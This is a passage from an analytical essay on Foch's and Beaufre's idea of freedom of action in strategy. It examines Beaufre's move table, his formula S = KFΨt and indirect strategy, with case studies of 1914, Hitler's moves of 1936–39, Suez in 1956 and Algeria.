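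Grandmaison had a point, since Foch's flank guard takes a quarter of the marching infantry and his timetable assumes patrols that are always in the right place. Kettler's success supports Grandmaison's argument less than it seems to, because Kettler's attacks were of a different kind. He kept a battalion out to guard his flank on the first day, and on the second he occupied two villages on his threatened flank before assaulting the main position. He also faced a passive opponent. Against a general willing to come out and fight, his 4,000 tired men in the snow would probably have been in serious trouble.

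The greater difficulty is firepower. Foch had written in 1903 that modern weapons make any manoeuvre under fire impossible, and his flank guard depends on one regiment with artillery delaying a whole division for hours. A defender facing Grandmaison's attack can use the same firepower to hold his front with part of his force and keep the rest free to strike back, so the attack does not take away his freedom of action. Foch did not follow this thought through. According to Dupas, he had said in 1897 that the fire one comes under is a secondary consideration.

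### August 1914

In August 1914 the French armies attacked in Lorraine and the Ardennes, and the Germans threw them back. Historians usually estimate that about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone.

Sources still disagree about how far Grandmaison's doctrine caused this. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914* draws on the papers of General de Castelnau, who commanded in Lorraine, and finds blaming the doctrine far too simple. It puts much of the responsibility on the high command for a disastrous plan. A study from the French Ministère de la Défense points out that Grandmaison was addressing officers concerned with strategy, and that others wrongly applied his ideas to handling troops in combat. It also doubts that many units had read the December 1913 regulations before the war. Marril (2014), in *L'offensive à outrance*, describes the all-out offensive as a doctrine that all the great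 military powers shared in 1914.

If Marril is right, the doctrine may explain why so many men died on every side, but it cannot by itself explain why the French did worse than the Germans in August 1914. The fighting that month still counts against the claim that attack protects the attacker, because the French attacked with great determination and the Germans could still manoeuvre and hit back. It is weaker evidence for the value of Foch's flank guards, because nobody can say how the same attacks would have gone with better protection.

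Foch came to share part of this criticism. In his memoirs, which Dupas quotes, he wrote that the faults of the army of 1914 came from its virtues. Its offensive spirit had come to exclude everything else, and led too often to tactics that were "aveugle et brutale" (blind and brutal) and to a simple, uniform strategy that was costly and could easily achieve nothing. He still believed in the offensive, but he now thought it needed more than ten times as many guns, and armoured vehicles to destroy the enemy's machine guns. He had begun to change his mind during the war, and in a report of November 1915 he gave up the sudden mass assault in favour of a series of attacks, each prepared by destroying the enemy's defences.

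Foch partly followed his own teaching as Allied commander in 1918. When the Germans attacked on 15 July, General Gouraud's army gave ground in what Dupas calls Foch's first real strategic retreat, and Foch then launched one offensive after another until the armistice. The army gave up ground to keep the main force intact, as the flank guard does at Petit-Rederching on a far smaller scale. General Pétain, who commanded the French armies, had pressed for this kind of defence more than Foch had. *Les divergences en matière de stratégie au sein du Haut commandement français*, a study of the quarrels among the French commanders, treats the choice between attack and defence that year as a false debate and finds that the real clash between Foch and Pétain was over how to concentrate their forces. Dupas reports two opposite verdicts on Foch's conduct of the war as a whole. Foch's biographer Louis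 Madelin thought he applied his principles eight times out of ten, while Liddell Hart thought he had to forget them before he could act. They could both be right, since Foch had taught his students both to protect themselves and to attack, and the first lesson worked much better in the war than the second.

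## How did Beaufre make freedom of action the definition of strategy?

Beaufre used freedom of action to define strategy, whereas Foch had used it to explain how a corps can carry out an order while an enemy tries to stop it. Beaufre (1962) first set out his argument in an article, *Vue d'ensemble de la stratégie*, which he made the opening chapter of his main book a year later.

### From two wills to one struggle

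Beaufre began with the usual definition of strategy, the art of using military forces to reach the ends set by policy, which he found with small differences in Clausewitz, Liddell Hart and a then-recent book by the French political thinker Raymond Aron. In *Uma Visão Geral da Estratégia*, the authorised Portuguese translation of the chapter, he objects that this definition is too narrow, because it mentions only military force, and too broad, because it also covers tactics and logistics, which deal with weapons and supplies much as an engineer deals with materials. Strategy, in his view, deals with an opponent who responds. Beaufre (1963), in *Introduction à la stratégie*, therefore calls it "l'art de la dialectique des volontés employant la force pour résoudre leur conflit" (the art of the dialectic of wills using force to resolve their conflict). A dialectic here is an exchange in which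 each side's moves respond to the other's.

One side in a conflict may want to conquer, another to protect its territory or keep things as they are. No single military result, such as destroying the enemy's army, suits all these aims. Beaufre argues that they all require the adversary to accept the conditions one wants to impose. He calls this the decision and says it happens in the adversary's mind, when the adversary becomes convinced that it is useless to start or continue the struggle.

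Each side therefore looks for the other's decisive point, where a blow would produce that conviction. It can seldom strike there at once, so it first carries out a preparatory manoeuvre to frighten, paralyse or surprise its opponent. A strategist has to choose both the decisive point, which depends on the adversary's weaknesses, and the manoeuvre that will bring it within reach. The adversary is doing the same, and the side that stops the other's manoeuvre and completes its own succeeds. Beaufre says this is what Foch meant by keeping one's freedom of action. In Shurkin's translation, he concludes that the contest of wills "boils down therefore to a struggle for liberty of action", which each side tries to keep for itself and deny to the other.

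The steps before this conclusion don't fully support it. Beaufre names two choices, and only the manoeuvre concerns freedom of action. A side can stop the enemy's manoeuvre, complete its own and find that it chose the wrong point, as Napoleon did at Moscow. Beaufre is more careful in his summary, where he writes that strategy is the art of "reaching the decisive point thanks to the liberty of action" that a correct economy of forces provides. Here freedom of action is a means of reaching the decisive point, which the strategist must still choose well.

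The argument also overlooks the possibility that each side stops the other, or that both complete their manoeuvres. Beaufre himself describes the first case when he writes about 1914. The armies balanced each other, and the decision came only after long mutual attrition had exhausted winners and losers alike. Both sides had lost freedom of action, so one side's loss was not automatically the other's gain. The second case would arise, for example, if two nuclear powers both carried out their war plans.

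The ability to carry out a manoeuvre is harder to relate to a decision in someone's mind. Beaufre's favourite example is Algeria, where the guerrillas could not defeat the French army but did not need to. When France accepted Algerian independence in 1962, its troops could still go almost anywhere in Algeria, but the government was no longer willing to continue the war. Beaufre could say that public opinion, cost and foreign pressure had narrowed the government's freedom of action. But freedom of action would then include what a government is willing to do, which makes it true almost by definition that a struggle of wills is a struggle for freedom of action. Poirier avoided this difficulty by treating the two struggles as separate.

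### What Beaufre added to Foch

Shurkin thinks Beaufre stayed close to Foch on the essentials, and imagines Foch reading him with delighted agreement. This is largely right about the psychology, since Foch had already called defeat a moral result, but Foch expected a battle to produce it. Beaufre's means range from nuclear bombing to propaganda and trade treaties, and the strategist selects those that will work on particular people. These people are ultimately the enemy's leaders, who can be influenced directly or through others. Hitler could work directly on Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, at Bad Godesberg and Munich in 1938. In other cases it may be easier to influence part of the public, an important ally or the United Nations. Beaufre thought such pressure could be enough when little was at stake, and that higher stakes might require force. His example of economic pressure,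 the 1935 sanctions against Italy, doesn't help his case, because they did not save Ethiopia from Italian conquest.

Beaufre also makes freedom of action two-sided. Foch's commander protects his own freedom so that he can carry out his plan. He may have to delay the enemy to do so, but the flank guard at Petit-Rederching has done its job once the corps has passed, even if the German division can then march wherever it likes. For Beaufre, taking away the adversary's freedom is as much an aim as keeping one's own. This makes sense in a conflict without a decisive battle, because a side that cannot win outright can still remove its opponent's options until giving in looks like the best one left.

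Beaufre was less respectful about how useful Foch's principles were. He reviewed the rules other strategists had proposed and concluded that most of them suited only particular circumstances. Mao Zedong's advice to retreat when the enemy advances, for example, suits a long guerrilla war but would be poor advice for the stronger army. Beaufre credited Foch with two rules, economy of forces and freedom of action, which he thought were the only ones that applied to every strategy. But he added that they applied so widely because they were very abstract, and that one could draw few practical conclusions from them, at least at first sight. He spent the next part of the chapter trying to supply what Foch had left out.

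### Dividing the means

A side that is far stronger than its enemy can paralyse the enemy's manoeuvre and still have enough left for the decisive blow. Beaufre considered this extremely rare. Normally a side needs economy of forces, because any forces it uses for protection, preparation or the decisive blow are unavailable for the other two.

The German attack in the west in May 1940, which Beaufre saw from French headquarters, illustrates this. Fewer than twenty German divisions faced the Maginot Line, the French frontier fortifications, to guard against an attack from there. About thirty invaded the Netherlands and northern Belgium, where the French expected the main blow, and drew the best mobile French and British troops north to meet them. About forty-five, with most of the tanks, came through the Ardennes, crossed the Meuse and reached the Channel behind the Allied armies. The Allies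 had roughly as many divisions in all, but the army that should have been their reserve had gone north, so they had little left to respond with.

The Germans could keep the first share small because they correctly judged that the French would not leave their fortifications in strength. A correct economy of forces therefore depends on knowing the opponent's intentions as well as his numbers.

### Nineteen moves from fencing

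To make freedom of action less abstract, Beaufre compared strategy to fencing. He described a situation by its time, its place and the quantity of material and moral forces present. He broke manoeuvre, which links one situation to the next, into nineteen types of move. Eight are offensive, six are defensive, and the other five concern the forces themselves, which a commander can concentrate, disperse, economise, increase or reduce. Beaufre defined the fourteen offensive and defensive moves in a table and gave examples, mostly from the Second World War.

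| Move | What a side does | Whose freedom of action it is meant to change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Strikes at a weak point | Its own, by taking the initiative | Normandy landings, 1944 |
| Surprise | Strikes at an unprotected weak point | Its own, by taking the initiative | German Ardennes offensive, 1944 |
| Feint | Threatens one point so that the enemy uncovers another | Its own, by taking the initiative | German attack on Holland, 1940 |
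| Deceive | Keeps the enemy unsure of its target or attitude | Its own, by preparing to take the initiative | Allied threat to Boulogne before the Normandy landings |
| Force | Strikes at a point despite resistance | The enemy's | El Alamein, 1942 |
| Wear down | Makes the enemy spend his strength on defence | The enemy's | Bombing of Germany |
| Pursue | Follows up an enemy who is trying to recover | Its own, by keeping the initiative | German campaign in France, 1940 |
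| Threaten | Takes up a position from which it could attack | The enemy's | Threat of a landing in France until 1944 |
| Guard | Places forces so that they can cover weak points in time | Its own, through security | Defence of Britain, 1940 |
| Parry | Protects a point under attack | Its own, through security | German defence in Normandy, 1944 |
| Riposte | Strikes back so that the enemy must drop his attack | Its own, by regaining the initiative | German Ardennes offensive, 1944 |
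| Disengage | Shifts so that the attack meets protected points | Its own, through security | Naval war to isolate Rommel in Libya |
| Dodge | Moves the attacked point out of reach | Its own, through security | German withdrawal to Lorraine, 1944 |
| Break off | Gives up a limited objective | Its own, through security | French armistice, 1940 |

Beaufre says that all these moves serve to gain or regain freedom of action or to take it from the adversary. But he describes the purpose of eleven of them in terms of a side's own freedom and only three in terms of the enemy's, though his definition of strategy suggests a more even balance. In practice, many of the moves affect both sides. A feint, for example, works only if the enemy shifts troops he should have left in place.

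The conditions Beaufre attaches to the moves are probably the most useful part of the scheme, because an officer could check a plan against them, which he could hardly do with the bare advice to keep his freedom of action. A parry must not expose another weak point. Guarding depends on calculating forces and times, as Foch did for the flank guard at Rohrbach. Wearing an enemy down also wears down the attacker, so it makes sense only for a side that has greater resources or loses less than it destroys. Beaufre gives Verdun in 1916 as an example, although French and German losses there were similar.

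The last row of the table is the most doubtful. Beaufre says that a side which breaks off must not give up anything decisive, and his example is the armistice of June 1940. But France left about three fifths of its territory under occupation and accepted terms that Germany imposed, which is a decision by Beaufre's own definition. He may have been thinking of the fleet and the African empire, since he and other French officers fought again from North Africa in 1943. But if later events determine whether an armistice was a surrender or a withdrawal, nobody can tell which it is at the time.

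Beaufre also drew up a parallel list for nuclear deterrence, to show that the moves were general. In this list, guarding means staying ahead of the adversary's technical progress, and the Soviet missile programme corresponds to the German Ardennes offensive of 1944. He found no equivalent for dodging and put a question mark.

Beaufre describes two doctrines for deciding which move to make. Under the first, which he calls rational dynamics, a commander concentrates strength against the enemy's main body in the main theatre. Beaufre traces it to Clausewitz's followers and blames it for Plan XVII, the French war plan of 1914. Under the second, which he calls the doctrine of combinations and associates with Liddell Hart, a commander tries to confuse and disperse the enemy and to strike him where he is weak. Rational dynamics suits the stronger side, or a weaker side whose enemy has spread his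 forces dangerously. Otherwise the weaker side has to rely on combinations. Beaufre thought a commander should choose by studying the particular case, and might well need both in turn.

### A plan with an answer to every reaction

Beaufre explains freedom of action most clearly when he describes how to combine moves into a plan. The planner has to foresee how the adversary might react to each action, whether by military, political or economic means, and have a reply ready for each reaction. So a plan preserves freedom of action if the planner can still achieve the aim however the adversary reacts. As on the roads to Bitche, the number of options matters less than how well they work against the enemy's opposition.

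Beaufre claimed that a well-made plan of this kind should carry no risk. He also thought it should show clearly how events would lead to a decision, and that French plans had failed to do so in 1870, in 1939, in Indochina and in Algeria.

Nobody could work out such a plan completely. With nineteen types of move, two moves by each side give 130,321 possible sequences, even without counting choices of time and place. Beaufre compared strategy to chess and wrote that an electronic brain might help, but could not foresee all the actions and reactions more than a few moves ahead. The strategist has to guess which factors are essential and reason about those, so the promised plan without risk is impossible.

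Beaufre also uses "freedom of action" to mean the room to act that the international situation leaves a state before it makes any plan. Allies and neutrals can narrow this room a great deal, as they did at Suez in 1956. In his definition of strategy, the two sides fight over freedom of action, whereas here it is a limit that a government has to estimate before it chooses how to fight. The two meanings are compatible, because a struggle partly determines how much room a state has afterwards, but Beaufre does not point out the difference.

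### The formula S = KFΨt

Later in the book Beaufre put strategy into a formula, which Captain de Laiudie quotes in a French staff-college paper on indirect strategy:

S = K × F × Ψ × t

F stands for material forces, Ψ (psi) for moral forces and t for time, while K is a factor specific to the case. Beaufre does not define S in this passage, but it is presumably the effect a strategy achieves. He wrote that material forces matter most in direct strategy, which relies mainly on armed force, and that the time is relatively short. In indirect strategy, moral forces matter most, material force is at a minimum and the time is much longer.

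If an independence movement has a tenth of the material forces that a direct strategy would require, but has twice the moral force and fights five times as long, the product of the three factors is the same (0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1). Beaufre thought that a well-constructed ideology and calculated combinations of actions could replace the missing force. He wrote approvingly, "C'est la matière grise qui remplace la force" (grey matter replaces force).

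The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody could replace them with real ones. Moral force has no unit, and K can take whatever value fits the outcome, so no war could contradict the formula. Beaufre says in his first chapter that strategy has no stable unit of measure, because weapons and opinions change too quickly. For example, an aircraft of 1945 was out of date by 1950.

The formula has problems even if one reads it only as a statement of how the factors are related. In a product, doubling any factor doubles the result, so none of them can matter more than the others. To give them different weights Beaufre would have needed exponents, as in KFᵃΨᵇtᶜ, with one set for direct strategy and another for indirect. Time raises a further difficulty. Two sides in the same war fight for the same length of time, so t cancels out when one compares them:

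S₁ / S₂ = (K₁ × F₁ × Ψ₁) / (K₂ × F₂ × Ψ₂)

Taken literally, this means that a long war helps the weaker side no more than the stronger. To make sense of Algeria, we have to assume that time affects Ψ, so that the French will to continue declined over nearly eight years of war while the rebels' will held. Beaufre surely meant this, though he did not write it.

Oddly, this formula for strategy in general also has no term for freedom of action or for the adversary. It omits place and manoeuvre too, although Beaufre had counted them among the elements of every strategic solution. All of these would have to go into K. The formula covers only what one side puts into a conflict, even though Beaufre had defined strategy in terms of a struggle between two.

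### Can there be an algebra of war?

Clausewitz had warned against treating war in this way. He wrote in *On War* that if war were a purely rational act, governments could compare the strength of their armies on paper without fighting, and he called this "a kind of war by algebra".

Beaufre agreed with more of this than his formula suggests. He thought war was too complex for any simple formula to master, unless the formula was self-evident, and he compared generals who looked for one to alchemists seeking the philosopher's stone. But he added that modern scientists had learned to turn one element into another by different methods. He hoped that the systematic study of conflict would succeed similarly and might even help prevent some wars.

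In the meantime, he regarded strategy as an art. He compared the strategist to a painter, who does not start from a complete set of rules but may use a few to check that a picture holds together. He also compared the strategist to a surgeon operating on a patient who is growing very fast, on a table that never stops moving, with instruments he had to plan at least five years earlier.

These comparisons suggest that the best defence of Beaufre's method is that algebra can show how quantities are related without giving their values, and a planner can use those relations to check his reasoning. A commander can use Beaufre's account of economy of forces in this way, to remember that troops used for protection are unavailable for the decisive blow and that the enemy has the same problem. Clausewitz's warning applies to S = KFΨt if anyone uses the formula to compare two sides, but not to the account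 of economy of forces, which doesn't require anyone to measure anything or predict who will win.

### Brodie and World Politics

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND and one of the founders of American nuclear strategy, reviewed Beaufre's book and its sequel on deterrence in *General André Beaufre on strategy* (Brodie, 1965). He wrote as a self-described pragmatist. According to Shurkin, he was deeply impressed but complained that Beaufre insisted on riding an "intellectual high horse". The review appeared in August 1965 in *Survival*, the journal of the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, where the two men continued the argument in December.

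Shurkin replies that Brodie knew the French language but apparently did not understand the French, whose generals like to question every premise and then build up a system step by step. This may explain Brodie's irritation, but it does not show that the method is useful. Beaufre argues that it is in his first chapter, where he blames the defeat of 1940 on a French habit of concentrating on tactics and equipment, which had seemed realistic, and neglecting strategy. He adds that modern weapons had not decided the war in Algeria. He had watched practical soldiers lose wars because they had not thought about what would make the enemy give in.

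This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks strategy can do without general ideas, but a weaker defence of Beaufre's own system, since the Germans won in 1940 without that system. Beaufre saw abstraction in American thinking too. He predicted that every American university would soon have an institute for strategy, producing piles of books of almost scholastic complexity, and he distrusted theories that relied on calculating probabilities.

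De Laiudie finds Beaufre's division into direct and indirect strategy clear and effective but too neat for actual conflicts. If strategy is a dialectic of wills, he argues, then all strategy is indirect, because each side has to outwit an opponent who is trying to do the same. Beaufre's formula partly supports this argument, since it treats the two kinds as different values of the same variables and sets no point at which one becomes the other. Beaufre could answer that he never meant to draw a sharp line, since he wrote that the two usually exist together and complete each other.

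*French Strategy Emergent*, a 1967 critique in the journal *World Politics*, applies Beaufre's definition of strategy as a dialectic to his own work. It argues that the dialectic is most pronounced there, between Beaufre the strategist and Beaufre the leading Gaullist, who supported President de Gaulle's policy of national independence. The critique still rates him as more precise than General Pierre Gallois, the better-known French writer on nuclear weapons.

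Beaufre's political loyalties do not affect his derivation, which either side in any conflict could use. He said that strategy is only a means and that its ends depend on policy and, behind policy, on philosophy. His loyalties matter more when he applies the theory, because a strategist has to judge how much freedom of action each side has. Someone who wants France to have its own nuclear weapons has a motive for finding that they would give France a great deal of that freedom. Freedom of action has no stable unit of measure, so a reader who suspects such a bias cannot easily correct for it.

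## How is freedom of action won when force is tightly limited?

Beaufre thought nuclear weapons had left states very little room to use force against one another, and that strategy had largely become the art of using what room remained. He called this indirect strategy. He believed France kept losing because it had failed to recognise indirect strategy, first when Hitler used it and again when the movements that ended the French empire did.

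### How deterrence limits choice

In *Introducción a la Estrategia*, the Spanish translation of his main book, Beaufre (2002) starts with two powers whose nuclear forces can each survive a first strike. Either could destroy the other's cities, but the victim could still hit back, so a massive attack would be a kind of suicide. An aggressor would therefore begin with limited action, and the defender would use just enough force to hold him while keeping the massive threat in reserve. Beaufre compares war under these conditions to a ladder that runs from local incidents through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Each side hopes to settle the matter on a low rung but can't be sure that the other won't climb.

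Beaufre concluded that only two kinds of violent conflict remained. In regions very important to the great powers, a state can strike hard for a few days, present the result as an accomplished fact and then negotiate, as Israel did in Sinai. In less important regions, it can fight a long war at fairly low intensity, as in Indochina and Laos. Anything else would probably turn into a nuclear war. He puts Korea in the second group, although two to three million people died there in three years, so "low intensity" can mean little more than that nobody used nuclear weapons.

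Beaufre knew that states had worked within such limits long before 1945, although nuclear weapons made the limits much tighter. In 1912 the Balkan allies who were beating Turkey had to give up on taking Constantinople because other powers feared that Russia would end up there. In Morocco, France had to accommodate British and Spanish interests.

This matters for the cases Beaufre relied on most, because nuclear weapons did little to limit France in any of them. Nobody had them in 1936, and they were never a realistic option in Algeria. His argument about deterrence explains quite well why the United States and the Soviet Union competed through other countries, but it is much less help in explaining why France lost its colonies.

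Beaufre defined indirect strategy as strategy that seeks a decision mainly by means other than military victory. In Liddell Hart's "indirect approach", by contrast, an army takes a roundabout route to a military victory, as the Allies did when they landed in North Africa in 1942. De Laiudie asks whether Beaufre's version still counts as strategy, since most of it belongs to politics and diplomacy. Beaufre answered that politics determines the aim and the resources committed to it, but someone must then combine the means as carefully as a general plans a campaign.

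### Exterior manoeuvre

Foch's flank guard wins freedom of action for the corps by holding a road junction. Beaufre argues that in indirect strategy, freedom of action depends almost entirely on factors outside the theatre of conflict: whether other states will intervene, how far they believe nuclear threats, and how much criticism a government and its public can stand. He calls action on these factors the exterior manoeuvre. It aims to tie the adversary down with many small deterrents, as the Lilliputians tied down Gulliver.

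A state or movement can appeal to international law, make the adversary's citizens feel guilty or rally votes at the United Nations. It can send weapons, advisers and "volunteers" to a friendly force. It can also threaten economic reprisals or direct intervention, even with missiles. Most of these measures leave the adversary's army physically able to cross a border or bomb a base, but his government expects to lose more than it would gain by doing so.

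For Beaufre, the manoeuvre must have real force somewhere behind it, and everything must fit a single political line. He thought the United States broke the second condition when it backed the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, because a country that preached liberal principles looked bad organising an invasion. France broke it by leaving Tunisia, Morocco and its colonies in sub-Saharan Africa while holding on to Algeria.

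Beaufre also thought that a side could capture a moral position as an army captures a hill, and then deny it to the enemy. The Soviet Union had made itself the champion of peace and anticolonialism while building nuclear weapons and keeping an empire. Beaufre noticed that such captures usually rest on principles the adversary already accepts. This suggests, although he doesn't draw the conclusion, that the exterior manoeuvre is likely to fail against a government that has little to fear from its own public or from foreign creditors. In the week of the Suez landings, Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian rising. The United Nations condemned that too, but the Soviet Union stayed.

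Beaufre was less convincing when he credited these manoeuvres to the Soviet Union. He cited the communist victory in China, the wars in Korea and Indochina, and the troubles in the Middle East, North Africa, Cuba, the Congo and Angola, and concluded that the Soviet Union had gained more in fifteen years than a great military victory could have brought it. The British historian Michael Howard objected that the world was less polarised than this and that Beaufre's theory left out many political and social factors, as Holden Reid (2014) recounts in *The Legacy of Liddell Hart*. Beaufre half conceded the point when he wrote that decolonisation had outrun Soviet expectations and given Moscow problems in Africa that it was not ready for. If he was right about that, much of what he took for Soviet skill was probably luck.

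### Interior manoeuvre: the artichoke

Once a side has some room to act, it must use that room in the place where it wants results. Beaufre calls this the interior manoeuvre, and its speed depends on how much force the side has.

The quick version is the artichoke manoeuvre, in which the attacker takes objectives one at a time, like the leaves of an artichoke. He picks one small enough for other states to accept its loss, seizes it by surprise, then stops and negotiates before later moving on to the next objective. Beaufre thought the attacker had about 48 hours, which he considered the shortest time in which international politics could react.

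The method works by changing the outside powers' choices. Before the seizure, they could have prevented it with a warning or by moving a few troops. Afterwards, they have to start a war to reverse it, and what they have lost looks too small to justify one.

This method fails when the attacker is too slow. In 1950 North Korea overran most of the South but could not take the bridgehead around Pusan, which gave the Americans time to intervene and a place from which to fight back. The method also fails when the attacker's objective no longer looks like the final one. Each seizure works because the attacker seems likely to be satisfied with it, but each also makes that harder to believe the next time. Beaufre thought an attacker might get round this by spreading the steps over many years. For the defender he recommended mobile forces that could arrive before the seizure was complete.

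### Interior manoeuvre: wearing an enemy out

The slow version suits a side that cannot win battles and tries instead to prolong the conflict until the stronger side tires of it. In *The Transformation of Strategy* (1966), Beaufre compares the stronger side to a lion attacked by mosquitoes. Guerrillas fight only when they have overwhelming superiority, and attack whatever the enemy leaves unguarded. They use terror and propaganda to stop the population from informing on them.

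Beaufre took another rule from T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who helped lead the Arab revolt against the Turks in the First World War. Lawrence spread his raids as widely as he could but took care not to drive the Turks out of Medina, because he wanted them to keep defending it and the railway that supplied it. Suppose an army must guard a thousand bridges, farms and depots against fifty men who could appear at any of them. If each post needs thirty soldiers, the army must commit 30,000. Those soldiers are not available for anything else, so the stronger side loses freedom of action without losing a battle.

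Since guerrillas lose men quickly, they need recruits and weapons from outside, preferably from bases just across a border. The exterior manoeuvre protects these bases by deterring the enemy from attacking them. Within the country, a success matters only for its effect on morale, and Beaufre noted that a lie might have the same effect. In 1956, for example, Egypt falsely claimed to have destroyed the French battleship *Jean Bart*.

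Beaufre thought a defender should hold a few important areas densely, never give them up, accept some insecurity elsewhere and carry out reforms that weaken the rebels' case. According to Shurkin, he considered announcing a deadline one of the worst mistakes a government could make, because the other side then knows how long it has to last. But Beaufre did not expect a purely local defence to win often. He wrote that a government that fights only the guerrillas is like a bull charging the red cape instead of the bullfighter.

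Beaufre's examples of guerrilla failure are Kenya and Malaya, where the guerrillas had no bases across a border. By 1966 he had added that the guerrillas in Malaya were Chinese, so the British also benefited from an ethnic division. Either reason might be enough to explain failure, and two cases are too few to tell which mattered.

He also made the method very hard to refute by writing that even a failed campaign sows seeds that grow later and wears out the enemy without wearing out the guerrillas. The first claim has some truth, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Kenya in 1963. The second contradicts his statement, a few pages earlier, that guerrilla forces suffer terrible attrition.

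### Hitler's moves, 1936–39

Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. That September, at Munich, he obtained the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and on 15 March 1939 he occupied Prague. Beaufre compared these gains to the leaves of an artichoke, taken one at a time. In Shurkin's summary of Beaufre's view, Hitler understood that British and French opposition was the real obstacle and that Austrian or Czech resistance mattered much less.

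The French army could not fight anything short of total war because of how its staff had planned since 1918. Beaufre describes officers who worked like engineers, calculating how many automatic weapons a kilometre of front needed and how many shells an attack required. Their calculations called for a continuous front and about a hundred divisions. France would not be ready to attack before the second year of a war, and until then a blockade would weaken Germany. Each step was defensible, but the plan gave the government no action it could take on a Saturday morning in March with the army it had in barracks. That army existed largely to train conscripts and to provide the core of the divisions that mobilisation would create. A caretaker cabinet, weeks away from an election, heard from its generals that any serious move meant mobilising, and it did no more than protest.

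Paul Reynaud, a conservative deputy who had taken up the ideas of Colonel Charles de Gaulle, saw this beforehand. In March 1935 he told the French parliament that the country's army did not match its foreign policy. France had promised to help allies in eastern Europe, but it was building an army that could only wait behind fortifications.

Beaufre wrote an article, "Paix-Guerre", on Hitler's strategy and the state between peace and war. Theatrum Belli's *Livre : Général Beaufre, Père de la stratégie française*, a review of General Hervé Pierre's biography, reports that the article was due to appear in January 1939. Beaufre published it anonymously because the army's commander, General Gamelin, controlled what officers could say in print, and it did not come out until August. Unless he revised it heavily in the meantime, he had described the method before Hitler took Prague.

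The French knew what they could not do themselves, but found Germany's freedom of action harder to judge. French intelligence counted labour and party formations as trained soldiers, and so greatly overestimated the force in the Rhineland. Only a few battalions had gone as far as the towns near the frontier, and the French did not know how little Hitler could have done if they had marched.

Munich fits Beaufre's scheme less well than the Rhineland. Hitler gained the Sudetenland by threatening Czechoslovakia for months until Britain and France agreed to hand it over, not by seizing it by surprise in 48 hours. France had meanwhile called up several hundred thousand reservists, so it did have an option between doing nothing and mobilising everyone. A small mobile force would have been useful in 1936, but it is hard to see what it could have done for Czechoslovakia, which had no border with France.

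A rival explanation is that French governments lacked the will to act, and that the army's structure reflected this. In January 1923 France occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, without a general mobilisation. The occupation was expensive, angered Britain and achieved little. French politicians did not want to repeat it, and over the next few years they shortened military service and built an army for defence. If this explanation is right, a fast intervention force would probably not have been used in 1936, since Britain opposed any action and the French public did not want a war. One point in favour of Beaufre's explanation is that reluctant ministers find it much easier to refuse when the only available plan requires calling up a million men.

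### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which was largely British and French owned. In October Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that it would attack Egypt and they would then intervene on the pretext of separating the two armies. Israel invaded Sinai on 29 October. British and French aircraft began bombing on 31 October, paratroops dropped around Port Said on 5 November, and the main force landed from the sea the next day. Britain had assigned about 45,000 men to the operation and France about 34,000, with Beaufre commanding the French land forces. They were winning easily, and their leading troops were about a quarter of the way down the canal, when Britain accepted a ceasefire from midnight on 6 November.

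Money was the main reason Britain halted the Suez operation in November 1956. Holders of sterling were selling it, and Britain lost roughly $280 million of its reserves that month, which took them below the $2 billion the Treasury regarded as the minimum. The United States would not support a British loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain stopped fighting, and then insisted on a withdrawal as well. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, told his colleagues on 6 November that £100 million had gone in a week. Historians have since put the loss at about a third of that, so the cabinet believed it had less freedom of action than it did. France had arranged its own credit from the Fund in October and wanted to continue, but could not without British ships, airfields and commanders. The last British and French troops left on 22 December.

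Beaufre blamed the lack of any exterior manoeuvre, which left military success with no effect on the outcome. He also thought the operation far too slow. The plan called for ten days of bombing and psychological warfare before the landing, which gave Egypt time to create a fait accompli of its own. It sank ships in the canal, closing the waterway the expedition was supposed to keep open. But resolve alone could not have made the operation fast, because Cyprus had no harbour large enough for the invasion fleet and the ships from Malta needed about six days to reach Egypt.

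Of the three cases, Suez offers the best evidence that one can judge freedom of action in advance. In letters that summer, President Eisenhower warned Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, that American opinion would not accept the use of force. In September the Treasury's senior official told Macmillan that sterling could not stand a war without American support. Anyone who had seen both warnings could have worked out that Britain would have only days to act. Macmillan knew how exposed Britain was, but he wrongly expected Eisenhower to tolerate the attack.

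Theatrum Belli offers a different explanation: the expedition was in trouble from the planning stage because the two allies wanted different things. Britain wanted free passage through the canal and the restoration of the company's rights, although these were due to expire in 1968. France hoped to win the Algerian war by bringing down Nasser, who supported the rebels, and this would have meant taking Cairo. A few more days would have given Britain the canal but left Nasser in power. This explains why the operation could hardly have satisfied both governments, but not why it stopped on 6 November.

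Britain's shortage of dollars seems to explain why it backed down better than the Soviet nuclear threat does. According to *French Strategy Emergent*, a French air general serving at the time believed that Britain gave way largely because of the threat. But the Soviet prime minister's letters of 5 November, which hinted at rocket attacks, went to both London and Paris, and France still wanted to go on.

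Beaufre's judgments of Israel show how easily a campaign's outcome can determine how he classifies it. In one passage he includes Sinai in the failure of Suez, but in others he cites Israel's campaigns as a good use of the artichoke method. Israel had to leave Sinai by March 1957, but it gained a United Nations force on the border and an open sea route to its southern port of Eilat. Whether that was a success depends on what one thinks Israel wanted, and Beaufre does not say.

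### Algeria, 1954–62

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war against French rule in Algeria on 1 November 1954. By Beaufre's figures, fewer than 30,000 guerrillas eventually tied down more than 300,000 French soldiers. From 1957 the French closed the Tunisian frontier with electrified fences, minefields and patrols, and thousands of trained FLN soldiers were stuck in Tunisia. In 1959 General Maurice Challe's offensives broke up most of the larger guerrilla units. The remaining guerrillas could survive but could not threaten French control of any city.

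The FLN did much better abroad. It sent representatives to the Asian-African conference at Bandung in April 1955, and that autumn its supporters got Algeria onto the United Nations agenda. In 1958 it set up a provisional government in exile, which several states recognised. This diplomacy also protected its bases. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft bombed Sakiet Sidi Youssef, a Tunisian border village from which the FLN operated, and killed about seventy people. Beaufre writes that the raid alone raised a storm of protest, and that world opinion kept France from acting against the bases in Tunisia and Morocco. The United States and Britain offered to mediate, and the French government fell in April over its response. *Clausewitz and Beaufre*, an essay comparing the two theorists, argues that one can identify an objective's significance only afterwards. The officers who ordered the Sakiet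 raid, for example, regarded it as a local reprisal.

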